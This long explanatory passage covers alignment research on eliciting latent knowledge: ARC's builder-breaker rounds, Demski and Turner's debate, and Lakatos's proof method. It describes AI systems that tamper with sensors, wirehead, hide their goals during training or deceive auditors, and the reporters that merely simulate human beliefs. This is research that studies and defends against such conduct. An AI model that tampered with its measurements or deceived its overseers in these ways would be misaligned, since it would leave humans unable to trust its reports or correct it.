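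The example of a careful robber shows why the shortcut is dangerous. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that the human won't believe he did. The reporter therefore immediately outputs that the diamond is safe. The vault's own AI might choose this kind of tampering because it is the only kind that the reporter fails to flag.

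This counterexample needs only some training cases in which it becomes clear what the human will believe before it becomes clear what is true. The human simulator doesn't have to use less computation than the direct translator overall. Several entries to the Alignment Research Center's later contest limited how many of the predictor's values a reporter could read. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, the entries that let the reporter choose which values to read faced a counterexample with "identical structure."

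### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one predictor. To find out if there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether node 38 has the same value as node 187. With a predictor in which those nodes stood for something else, its answers would be gibberish. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so it would give plausible answers with any predictor that stored these in the same way. The eighth strategy therefore penalizes a reporter for working well with many predictors, for example by the logarithm of their number.

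The rationale is that the human model is already known, so a good translation between the two models also reveals a lot about the predictor. Describing the translator and the predictor together might then take little more than describing the predictor alone, in which case the translator would be penalized less for its complexity.

Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so Christiano and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches for the simplest one. If *C* stands for complexity, their penalty is roughly

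*R* = *C*(reporter) + *C*(predictor) − *C*(simplest predictor that works with the reporter).

The last two terms nearly cancel for a good translator, because almost no predictor simpler than the real one would work. For the human simulator, the last term is small, so the penalty is high.

In the invented example, 30 layers of abstraction would give the translator a complexity of 1,500,000 units, compared with 1,000,000 for the simulator. Suppose that the predictor has a complexity of 2,000,000, that only the real predictor works with the translator, and that a predictor with almost no complexity works with the simulator. The translator's penalty is still 1,500,000, but the simulator's rises to 3,000,000, so training selects the right reporter.

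The breaker responds with a simulator that has memorized the predictor. Before each answer, the simulator makes a random spot check of the predictor and answers nonsensically if it doesn't match the memorized one. It therefore works with only one predictor and takes very little extra time. In the example, memorizing the predictor adds 2,000,000 units to the simulator's complexity, so it still loses to the translator. But if memorizing the predictor adds only 300,000 units, the simulator's total complexity is 1,300,000 and it beats the translator.

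So the breaker needs a predictor with a short description. The earlier counterexamples also require it to have a huge number of nodes. A model of low-level physics could have both properties, because it represents a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

However, the predictor also has to know where the atoms start out, and some of them are in people. Its description of the starting conditions must therefore include everything it knows about human psychology, so it won't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the strategy, because both reporters capture how humans answer questions and so help equally to describe that part of the predictor. The rest of the predictor would still have to make up the difference. But they say the question "isn't completely settled."

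### Penalizing inconsistency

The human simulator optimizes each answer separately to be convincing. The ninth strategy compares a reporter's answers across many situations. A human might notice two cases with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably reporting what a human could detect.

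Christiano and colleagues also illustrate a subtler sign with made-up numbers. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI stops him. Across a range of situations, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors to make the diamond look safe. Some of its plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The humans see this but attach no importance to it, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor has learned that this access helps to corrupt the camera, so it puts the chance at 49%.

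For these plans, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, while the humans would expect about 2%. The human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor's videos and uses the human model to infer what would explain it. Since humans consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, the simulator assigns about 25% to each. It assigns well under 1% to both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If the two were independent, that figure would be about 6%.

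The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance of a successful defence, and about a 0.5% chance of both, as expected if the two are independent. They might not be independent, since the AI might have the resources for only one of them. But Christiano and colleagues argue that in cases like this the human simulator will always show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator, so a penalty on such correlations would favour the direct translator.

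This could make cheating take far more computation. If the humans choose the situations at random, a bad reporter can't predict which other answers its own will have to match. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A verifier with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without seeing each other's questions. The builder hopes that staying consistent will take the least computation when the reporter tells the truth.

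The breaker needs a cheating strategy that passes the checks and is easier to carry out than direct translation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that one always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, whereas in practice people choose between consistent stories partly by preferring simple models that have worked before. For this check, the cheating strategy is to start with the human simulator's answers, find correlations that would reveal the cheating, and adjust the answers to remove them.

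To adjust them in the right direction, the cheat has to determine whether the humans expect the diamond to look safe too often or not often enough. Running the predictor many times would reveal this but take a lot of computation. The breaker therefore assumes that an intermediate model exists, slightly better than the human one and much smaller than the predictor. If the human net has size *N*, the intermediate model might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup> × *N*. The cheat could then run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the direct translator.

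Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight." They think some consistency check might well give the direct translator a large computational advantage. But the human model contains real errors, so honest answers will sometimes look inconsistent to a human, and the cheat can look more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea whether this problem rules out the approach.

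### How much the nine failures have in common

The counterexamples to the first three strategies have the same structure. Each time the builder finds someone better informed to label the data, the breaker supposes that the reporter simulates that person instead. The fourth strategy fails differently, because the humans adopt a model that leaves them unable to label anything of interest.

The penalties on complexity, computation time and inconsistency all depend on comparing the difficulty of simulating or fooling a human with the difficulty of translation. The first depends mainly on the human model, while the second grows with the predictor. The penalty on reporters that fit many predictors relies on the same comparison and on the assumption that the predictor is simple to describe. A huge model of simple physics could serve as the test case for most of these rounds.

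The nine failures are therefore not independent reasons to think that ELK is hard. An argument that translation never becomes more complex than simulating a human would restore the complexity penalty and remove the memorizing simulator's advantage. But such an argument would depend on claims about what neural networks learn, and the worst-case method is meant to avoid relying on those claims unless the builder can show that the alternative is impossible.

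After the cascade, Christiano and colleagues still thought it possible that ELK could be solved. They first thought that the core of the problem was to find any loss function that preferred the direct translator. By the end, several of their techniques could do this in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty. If there was one, they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. In its announcement, ARC described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult.

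The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues had no clear counterexample, partly because it was still vague. It would examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor contains a matching structure. For example, one neuron might represent the diamond being in the room after 10 minutes and be strongly connected to another that represents it being there after 11. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searched for a consistent story. A penalty that could distinguish these reasons might be hard to cheat, but the researchers couldn't define exactly what a reason was.

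They would also use several of the defeated penalties if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and distrust a plan if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training but failed later would most likely be acting like a human simulator, so a reporter that raised an alarm no human would have raised would deserve more trust. This works only if nothing in training rewards reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues think the approach could plausibly work for ontology identification, but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to do their own learning or planning.

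The table lists what each counterexample assumes beyond the basic test case, in which the predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets.

| Strategy | Counterexample | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | The reporter simulates a human observer | Nothing in training favours the direct translator |
| Let a human operator label plans | The reporter makes the best inference it can in the human net | The AI later uses knowledge that the human net lacks |
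| Use AI help to extend human science | The reporter simulates the best-informed human that the budget allows | Gradient descent learns some things much more cheaply than science does, and a solution must be competitive |
| Have humans adopt the best-predicting net | Ontology mismatch: the humans can no longer label facts about diamonds | The best net drops familiar concepts or changes their meaning |
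| Penalize complexity | The direct translator is more complex than the human simulator | Translation keeps getting more complex as the predictor grows |
| Penalize computation time (open) | The human simulator answers faster than the direct translator | Inference problems in training are not too hard, and no available dataset changes this |
| Penalize dependence on late-computed variables | The reporter stops once it knows what the human will believe | Further values are very expensive, and the human's belief is sometimes settled before the truth |
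| Penalize compatibility with many predictors (not fully settled) | The human simulator memorizes the predictor and checks for it | The predictor is huge but has a short description |
| Penalize inconsistency across inputs (open) | The reporter adjusts its answers to pass the checks | A successful cheat exists and costs less than translation, perhaps with the help of an intermediate model |

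## The case for using the game to clarify concepts

After nine rounds, ARC had no solution, but it could name the assumptions behind each failure. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski treats this kind of result as a main reason to play the game. Deconfusion is research that aims to make a concept clear enough to reason with before anyone tries to solve problems stated in terms of it. The word comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2018 described deconfusion as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *Deconfusion*).

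### A cooperative game

In ARC's description, one player wins each round. Demski finds it more useful to think of the game as cooperative, because both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. Together they explore the possible proposals and identify the kinds that won't work. The breaker is mainly responsible for making sure they don't accept a plan that would fail, and the builder for making sure they don't discard one that would have worked.

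The builder aims for what Demski calls a robust plan, an argument for safety that rests on few assumptions, all explicit and as plausible as possible. Each step of reasoning must be sound, and the conclusion must be a safety guarantee worth having. Demski mostly assumes that AI safety needs such plans, and acknowledges that anyone who doubts the arguments for AI risk will doubt this too.

The breaker can attack such an argument by describing a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or a case in which every assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. The second kind of case exposes a gap in the reasoning, which the builder can fill by arguing in more detail from the same assumptions or by adding another assumption.

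### Counterexamples are not predictions

Wireheading is when an agent that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. Demski thinks the wireheading argument is a breaker's move rather than a forecast, though someone who reads a lot of alignment research could easily conclude that the field is confident such agents will wirehead. The breaker claims only that reward signals can't rule out an agent that wireheads. If a builder's plan relied on agents wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't. A breaker can raise both objections, against different plans, even though they would contradict each other as predictions.

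The human simulator is a counterexample of the same kind. Whatever behaviour people try to teach through feedback, a model that represents the feedback process in detail and aims for good ratings would also fit that feedback. Such a model might take control of the reward signal or manipulate the raters. Demski wants counterexamples that, like this one, defeat as many similar proposals as possible, and he thinks any robust plan has to rule out this kind of model.

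He describes one attempt to do so, by Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback only on the state it is in. A corrupted reward circuit will output a high number, so the agent can never observe anything that contradicts the hypothesis that value is whatever number the circuit outputs. Everitt and colleagues proposed letting feedback cover other states. Humans could then describe a hypothetical in which the agent tampers with its reward, and give that hypothetical a low value.

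Demski considers this significant progress, but the breaker can reply that if humans in some other state judge the agent, it may try to manipulate those humans. The exchange still clarifies the problem by showing that it concerns any process that produces feedback, not just tampering with a circuit, as it first appeared.

### Playing for a probable conclusion

Demski argues that the game doesn't require worst-case reasoning, which may seem a poor fit for people who are still trying to understand a problem. A builder can argue that a plan will *probably* work, and the breaker still looks for counterexamples. A builder who thinks a counterexample is improbable has to state the assumption that makes it improbable.

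He illustrates this in an exchange with Alex Turner, who objected that the game leads researchers away from promising solutions. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be unacceptable if failure means catastrophe, but with billions of coins it is small enough for the builder to ignore.

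The breaker can also argue that an improbable story is one of many. If a proposal could fail in a hundred independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 10%, and a builder who dismissed the stories one at a time would miss this combined risk.

### Safety margin

Demski suggests measuring a plan's redundancy by its safety margin, the number of confident assumptions that can fail without compromising the case for safety. In his example there are three assumptions, *A*, *B* and *C*, and three arguments, each of which uses a different pair:

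- *A* and *B* imply safety.
- *A* and *C* imply safety.
- *B* and *C* imply safety.

If only *A* is false, the last argument still works. If only one of the other assumptions is false, one of the arguments still works too. If two fail, no argument is left, so the safety margin is 1. A plan with a single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of zero, and Demski says researchers would love to have even that.

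Redundancy can help a great deal. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, an argument that uses two of them has an 81% chance that both are true. The chance that at least one of the three arguments has true assumptions is 97.2%. But this calculation requires the assumptions to be independent, and arguments that are counted separately may share a weakness. For example, a plan that combined ARC's penalties on complexity and computation time might seem to have two defences, but a large enough predictor might defeat both.

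Demski worries instead that people could raise the safety margin they claim by lowering their standards. A paper might report a margin of six when none of its arguments is conclusive.

### Words that keep coming back

When the game goes well, the arguments become more detailed. Demski distinguishes an early game, in which plans and objections are very informal, from a late game, in which they are very formal. A fiddly technical objection to an informal plan is a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole idea was doomed should have attacked the idea instead. Sometimes a breaker feels that a plan is doomed but can find only technical flaws. These are still worth pointing out, because they help the builder if the feeling is wrong and rule out one version of the plan at a time if it is right.

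Between the early game and the late one, players notice that they keep using the same few words, such as "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs". A builder might propose an AI that doesn't optimize too hard. Until someone defines "too hard", the breaker can't tell which systems the proposal covers, and the builder can't tell whether a counterexample is one of them. Demski sees deconfusion as the response. He uses the idea to connect Christiano's style of research, which keeps revising partial solutions until the problem becomes clear, with MIRI's, which puts more weight on clarifying the concepts. He warns against applying the idea too literally to the people involved.

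Demski suggests playing the game with the goal of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI, until the player has a vague but plausible plan in English. The player then asks which terms need a more rigorous definition before anyone can fill in or judge the plan. Trying to define them may turn up other unclear concepts.

He recommends playing the game on the whole problem at least for a while, because the field's established sub-problems, such as reward hacking, don't fit together into one specific plan. Someone who solves a sub-problem in isolation can't be very confident that the solution will be useful.

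The concepts that come out of this work need not be perfect. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, looks for "true names", concepts that don't fall apart under optimization pressure. Demski finds this too restrictive and offers quantilizers as a counterexample. A quantilizer doesn't take the action it rates highest. It starts from a distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those a human might take, and chooses at random from the top-rated fraction *q*. If a human would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, then

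*P*(catastrophe) ≤ *p* / *q*.

For example, if *p* is one in a million and the quantilizer chooses from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. The bound holds for any definition of catastrophe, as long as *p* is small under that definition. It gets weaker as *q* shrinks and the system optimizes harder, and it guarantees nothing once *q* is as small as *p*. It also makes "too much optimization" precise, since anyone who knows *p* and the risk they can accept can work out how small *q* may be.

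### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Nearly sixty years before Demski's post, Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, described a similar process in mathematics. He sets it in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher and pupils argue about Euler's formula for polyhedra,

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2,

in which *V* counts the corners, or vertices, *E* counts the edges and *F* counts the faces. An ordinary cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Cauchy:

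1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so it remains to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the flattened faces until all of them are triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total again stays the same, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

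Lakatos argues that a proof like this breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas, which gives critics more to attack. One pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube, which takes away a face but no edges or vertices. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a lemma while the cube still satisfies the formula. The teacher repairs the proof by removing only triangles on the boundary, but soon has to repair it again.

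A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. Another pupil imagines a cube with a cubic hollow inside it. The inner and outer surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. The hollow cube also refutes the first lemma, because it won't stretch flat after losing a face from either surface. Two nineteenth-century mathematicians, Lhuilier and Hessel, came upon this case through mineral collections with crystals enclosed in other crystals.

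One pupil wants to give up the conjecture. The others try Lakatos's three main strategies, as Baskent (2012) identifies them in *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*.

**Monster-barring** redefines a term to exclude a counterexample. A pupil, Delta, says that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. His critics respond with two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form one connected surface but give a total of 3. Delta adds a clause to exclude them, and has to keep adding more. He could end the argument by defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, but the formula would then be true by definition and uninformative.

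**Exception-barring** restricts the claim. Beta first limits the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, but finds that he has forgotten the joined tetrahedra. He then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Lakatos's teacher objects that this smaller domain may still contain exceptions, and that it excludes many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. Beta also chose his restriction without examining the proof.

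**Lemma-incorporation** means finding the lemma that failed in the proof and making it a condition of the theorem. The proof's first step works only if the polyhedron can be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the teacher calls such polyhedra "simple" and claims the formula only for them. This excludes both the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra.

A pupil then puts a small cube on a larger one, which leaves a ring-shaped face around the small cube's base. The solid is simple but gives a total of 3. The second step fails this time, because one diagonal doesn't cut a ring into two pieces. The teacher adds the condition that every face be "simply-connected", meaning that any diagonal divides it in two. Gregory Currie writes the general pattern in logical notation. The conjecture ∀*x*(*Px* → *Qx*), that every polyhedron satisfies the formula, becomes ∀*x*(*P*′*x* → *Qx*), where *P*′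 stands for the conditions the proof needs.

| Solid | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* | What fails in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Nothing, after repairs to step 3 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Step 1 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Step 1 |
| Small cube on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Step 2 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Unstated assumptions in steps 1 and 2 |

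The cylinder shows why the new condition has to come from the proof. It has no vertices, and therefore no diagonals, so it meets the condition on faces trivially. A rule that polyhedra must have at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder, but also the cube. The pupils do better to state an assumption everyone had taken for granted, such as that a face has at least one diagonal.

By this stage the theorem is no longer about polyhedra in the ordinary sense. A globe with a political map drawn on it also meets the conditions, if no country or sea forms a ring. Lakatos thinks that proofs and refutations replace everyday concepts with new ones in this way. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) reproduces a footnote in which he accepts that polyhedra may at first have little in common except their name, and says that this changes over centuries as theoretical classification replaces the naive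 kind.

### How an alignment builder repairs a proposal

All three strategies have counterparts in ELK. A builder could bar a monster by insisting that the predictor never really "knew" the diamond was gone, since ARC has no formal definition of knowledge. A breaker can also abuse a word by stretching its meaning. Late in Lakatos's dialogue, another pupil defends Delta by arguing that early geometers never had such strange solids in mind, and that the critics had stretched the concept without noticing. ARC guards against similar stretching by refusing counterexamples in which someone replaces a diamond's carbon atoms over many years.

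ARC narrowed its claim by setting aside predictors that learn or plan and concentrating on ontology identification. Like Beta's retreat, this excluded an unknown part of the difficulty, and the narrower claim still faced more counterexamples.

The proposal to penalise complexity relied on a hidden lemma, that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The breaker refuted this lemma with a predictor that keeps growing. Following Lakatos, the builder could turn the lemma into a condition and claim only that, if both reporters fit the data equally well, the penalty favours the direct translator whenever translation is simpler than simulating a human. This claim is more precise than the original proposal, and experimenters could look for evidence that real models meet the condition.

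A builder who accepts the worst-case standard can't stop at adding a condition, though. A mathematician who adds the word "simple" still has a theorem about the remaining polyhedra, but the SmartVault's owner has to protect the diamond whether or not the predictor meets the condition. ARC's builder therefore usually changes the training to make the lemma true or unnecessary. The penalty on reporters that fit many predictors was one such change. The pupils can't do the same, because they can't change how many edges a cube has. In Demski's probabilistic version of the game, the builder can keep the condition and argue about how likely it is to hold. But a condition such as "training doesn't produce a human simulator" would assume what the builder has to show, just as defining polyhedra by Euler's formula would assume the theorem.

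### Whether the concepts have become clearer

ARC's vocabulary is the best evidence that the game has clarified concepts. A general worry that an AI might tell people what they expect to hear became a distinction between two reporters, and Friedl and colleagues later proved theorems about a version of that distinction. The game has done less to clarify other words it depends on, such as "know" and "plausible".

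There is less evidence that the game clarifies the words on Demski's list. He doesn't trace a better definition of "agent" or "values" to any actual game. Quantilizers do clarify one sense of "optimization", but he presents them as an example of good work and doesn't claim that a builder and a breaker produced them. Other results in the theory of agents also came without a planned game. One commenter on his post thought that nobody had yet divided alignment into even two sub-problems that people could work on separately, which suggests that the field still lacks good terms for its parts.

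The history of polyhedra also offers only qualified support. Lakatos describes his dialogue as a "rationally reconstructed" history, and the real one was much slower. Lhuilier published the hollow cube in 1812–13, and Hessel rediscovered it about twenty years later. In between, the mathematician Crelle claimed in a textbook to prove the formula for all polyhedra. According to Lakatos, mathematicians of the time hushed up such cases, dismissed them as monsters or listed them as exceptions, and almost never went back to the proof to find the faulty lemma.

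ARC's rules prevent some of this neglect, because every new proposal has to handle the earlier counterexamples. But Lakatos's pupils always have a proof to go back to, whereas an alignment builder often has only a rough idea of why a strategy should work. The builder has to write down that reasoning and its assumptions before a counterexample can show which assumption was false.

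## The objection that counterexamples exclude likely solutions

A counterexample can reveal an assumption that a proposal depends on. Researchers can then find out how often the assumption fails, or drop the proposal and look for one that doesn't need it. Alex Turner thinks the builder–breaker game pushes them to drop the proposal. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he complained that the game encourages researchers to condition on one speculative danger after another until they are working in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space."

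Suppose, for illustration, that a simple training method has a 70% chance of working. The breaker describes the 30% case in which it fails, and the researchers design a new method for that case. If this happens four times, and each counterexample adds an independent assumption with a 30% chance of being true, they end up designing for a situation with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. A method that worked in every case would still be worth having. But if nobody finds one, the researchers have spent their time on an improbable case and abandoned a method whose 70% chance of success they might have raised.

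### Rewarding an agent for approaching a diamond

Turner's example starts with an agent pretrained to predict data and imitate demonstrations. He conjectures that this agent would know about training processes in general without modelling its own in detail. Its trainers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. They reward the agent for approaching a diamond, but not for approaching other objects.

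As in Demski's wireheading argument, an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants rewards would both walk to the diamond. Turner asks which of the two this training would produce. The pretrained agent already has a concept of a diamond, and the first updates might connect that concept to its decisions. The agent would then soon earn its rewards, so training would be unlikely to build a circuit that models the training process. Turner accepts that this argument may fail.

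But he doesn't think that possibility justifies an extremely complicated scheme to stop the agent from modelling its feedback. He often sees builder–breaker arguments end with the conclusion that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work. He would rather ask which training settings would make an agent model its feedback precisely. For example, he suggests taking an agent trained by imitation, using interpretability tools to find the concepts behind its decisions, and seeing which of those concepts reinforcement learning connects to the reward.

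Turner also separates two decisions that he thinks the game treats as one. If researchers had to choose a training scheme tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities of the counterexamples. If they are deciding whether an approach deserves more work, their present uncertainty counts for less, because the work might remove it. Demski replied that in the first case researchers should ideally build nothing, just as someone with no training who has one day to design a bridge should probably not deliver a design.

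### What the exchange settled

Demski replied that the builder can make every argument Turner had made. He sees the game as a heuristic search, in which players examine the most promising proposals in more detail and return to neglected ones when the others start to look worse. A player who treats each counterexample as conclusive will forget to return to the neglected proposals. Demski suspected that this was a flaw in how people, perhaps including himself, apply the game, and saw no reason for the game itself to be biased. He also agreed that when a breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it.

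Turner sketched how such a game might go. The breaker says that the agent might seize control of its reward, and the builder replies that this is possible but unlikely. The breaker asks which learning algorithm the builder has in mind, then looks for a way that algorithm could produce the failure. Turner agreed that this would be productive. He said he had been criticizing the game as he remembered practising it, without distinguishing that from the ideal version. He had mostly meant that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty.

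Experimental evidence matters less in ARC's version of the game than in Demski's probabilistic one. ARC uses a worst-case standard, so a counterexample would still defeat a proposal even if an experiment showed that the failure was rare.

The two still disagreed about the diamond example. Demski argued that a large enough network will contain, by chance, some small subnetworks that already behave as intended and others that model the training process, so training must actively favour the first kind. Turner expected it to do so, because simple features unrelated to the training process would reduce the loss fastest. He also objected that Demski's argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one.

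Demski would consider the problem of AIs that hide their goals during training basically solved if there were good reason to think that some measure of simplicity excluded models of the training process. But the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well model the universe, including the training. He thought that loss functions would probably have to examine a network's internal workings as well as its outputs. Turner replied that his claim was weaker. The agent might eventually model its training and even deceive people, but it would start with low-level features, such as edge detectors, and these would steer what it learned later.

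Turner added that an agent could value both diamonds and rewards without disaster. Demski answered with an agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses about value is right. Under the first, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 2, and under the second the values are reversed. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 51%, option B has an expected value of 1.51 and option A has 1.49. An agent that maximizes expected value always chooses B, even though the difference is small, whereas one that bargains between the hypotheses divides the outcomes evenly. Demski didn't see why reinforcement learning would produce the bargaining kind by default. Turner expected that it might, because a plan that served several of the agent's motives would have more support than a plan that served one.

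Demski also admitted to a bias against experiments, because he doesn't see how to extrapolate with much confidence from today's observations to highly capable systems. He compared doing so to trying to learn about the landscape beyond the next hill by looking only at this side.

### Searching for truth without labels

Several research groups have since tested assumptions on which ARC's counterexamples depend. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without using any human labels, which would leave a reporter no labels to imitate. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds the answer "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability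 that each version is true. If these probabilities are *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>, the loss for one question is

[*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>)]² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes answers of 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

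Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe that outputs (1, 0) when the feature is present and (0, 1) when it is absent has zero loss, the same as a perfect truth detector. They also proved that, under a corrected version of the loss, one can change a probe to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

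The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took prompts containing film reviews, added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each, and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of those trained by contrast-consistent search identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, earlier examples showed that Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted her wrong answers on new texts about companies.

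A probe that predicts Alice's opinion resembles a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues caution that when her opinion was explicit, the probe may have learned something simpler, such as whether the same word appeared twice in the prompt. They made the opinion hard to miss by telling the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. These results show that the failure can occur, but not how often it would with ordinary prompts.

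They support ARC's suspicion that consistency isn't enough to establish truth, although contrast-consistent search is a much simpler check than ARC's ninth strategy. They may also weaken the case for penalizing complexity. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a human simulator had to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If the predictor already represents what a person believes, a reporter could read off that belief about as easily as the truth, and the penalty could fail even with a small predictor.

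### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to sometimes give a wrong answer even though they had learned the right one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

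The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is close to ARC's first strategy of training on easy questions. A probe can succeed on Alice's prompts by finding either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, and only testing it on Bob's questions can show which one it found.

The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method closed about 75% of the gap between them. It closed 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training ones. The researchers also built an anomaly detector trained only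 on Alice's easy questions, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

These numbers count against the idea that honest generalization would be a lucky accident. However, the result depended on which layer the probe was trained on. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on familiar data. This rule did not require any of Bob's questions.

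The training method also affected the results. The quirky models had mostly been fine-tuned through small additions to their weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the share of the gap closed by the best method fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. When they varied the wording of the prompts more, the share closed by contrast-consistent search on one model fell from 67% to zero, while the best method's share fell only from 87% to 83%. These experiments begin to address Turner's question about training settings, though they test a probe rather than an agent that learns from rewards.

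### A diamond vault written in Python

The quirky models were trained to answer questions, whereas ARC's predictor forecasts sensor readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to ARC's setup. It introduces four datasets in which a model predicts several measurements of an outcome, and a detector has to tell whether the outcome really happened or something tampered with the measurements.

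One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has overwritten the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements therefore come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

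The training data for the vault contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement falsely indicated a diamond. Roger and colleagues trained the simplest detector only on the trusted programs, as in ARC's first strategy. They also tried less direct methods, such as training a probe to detect programs whose measurements disagreed, hoping that it would also detect tampering that had falsified every measurement.

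Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault. Roger and colleagues say in their discussion that none of them came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary of the datasets they say all four did. The results were worse on a dataset of stories about AIs that try to reach a profit target or trick an auditor, where some probes trained on trusted stories did worse than chance, tending to rate successful deceptions above real successes. On a fourth dataset, about whether programs that pass their tests are correct, no method came close to a probe trained on the true labels.

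Of the four datasets, the stories are the best evidence that the failure in ARC's first counterexample can happen without anyone training a model to simulate a human. A probe that fits every trusted example can generalize in the wrong direction. The failure on the programming dataset is weaker evidence, because the underlying model wasn't good at predicting test results and may have had little knowledge to elicit. None of the datasets shows how often a trained AI would tamper on its own, since the researchers arranged the tampering.

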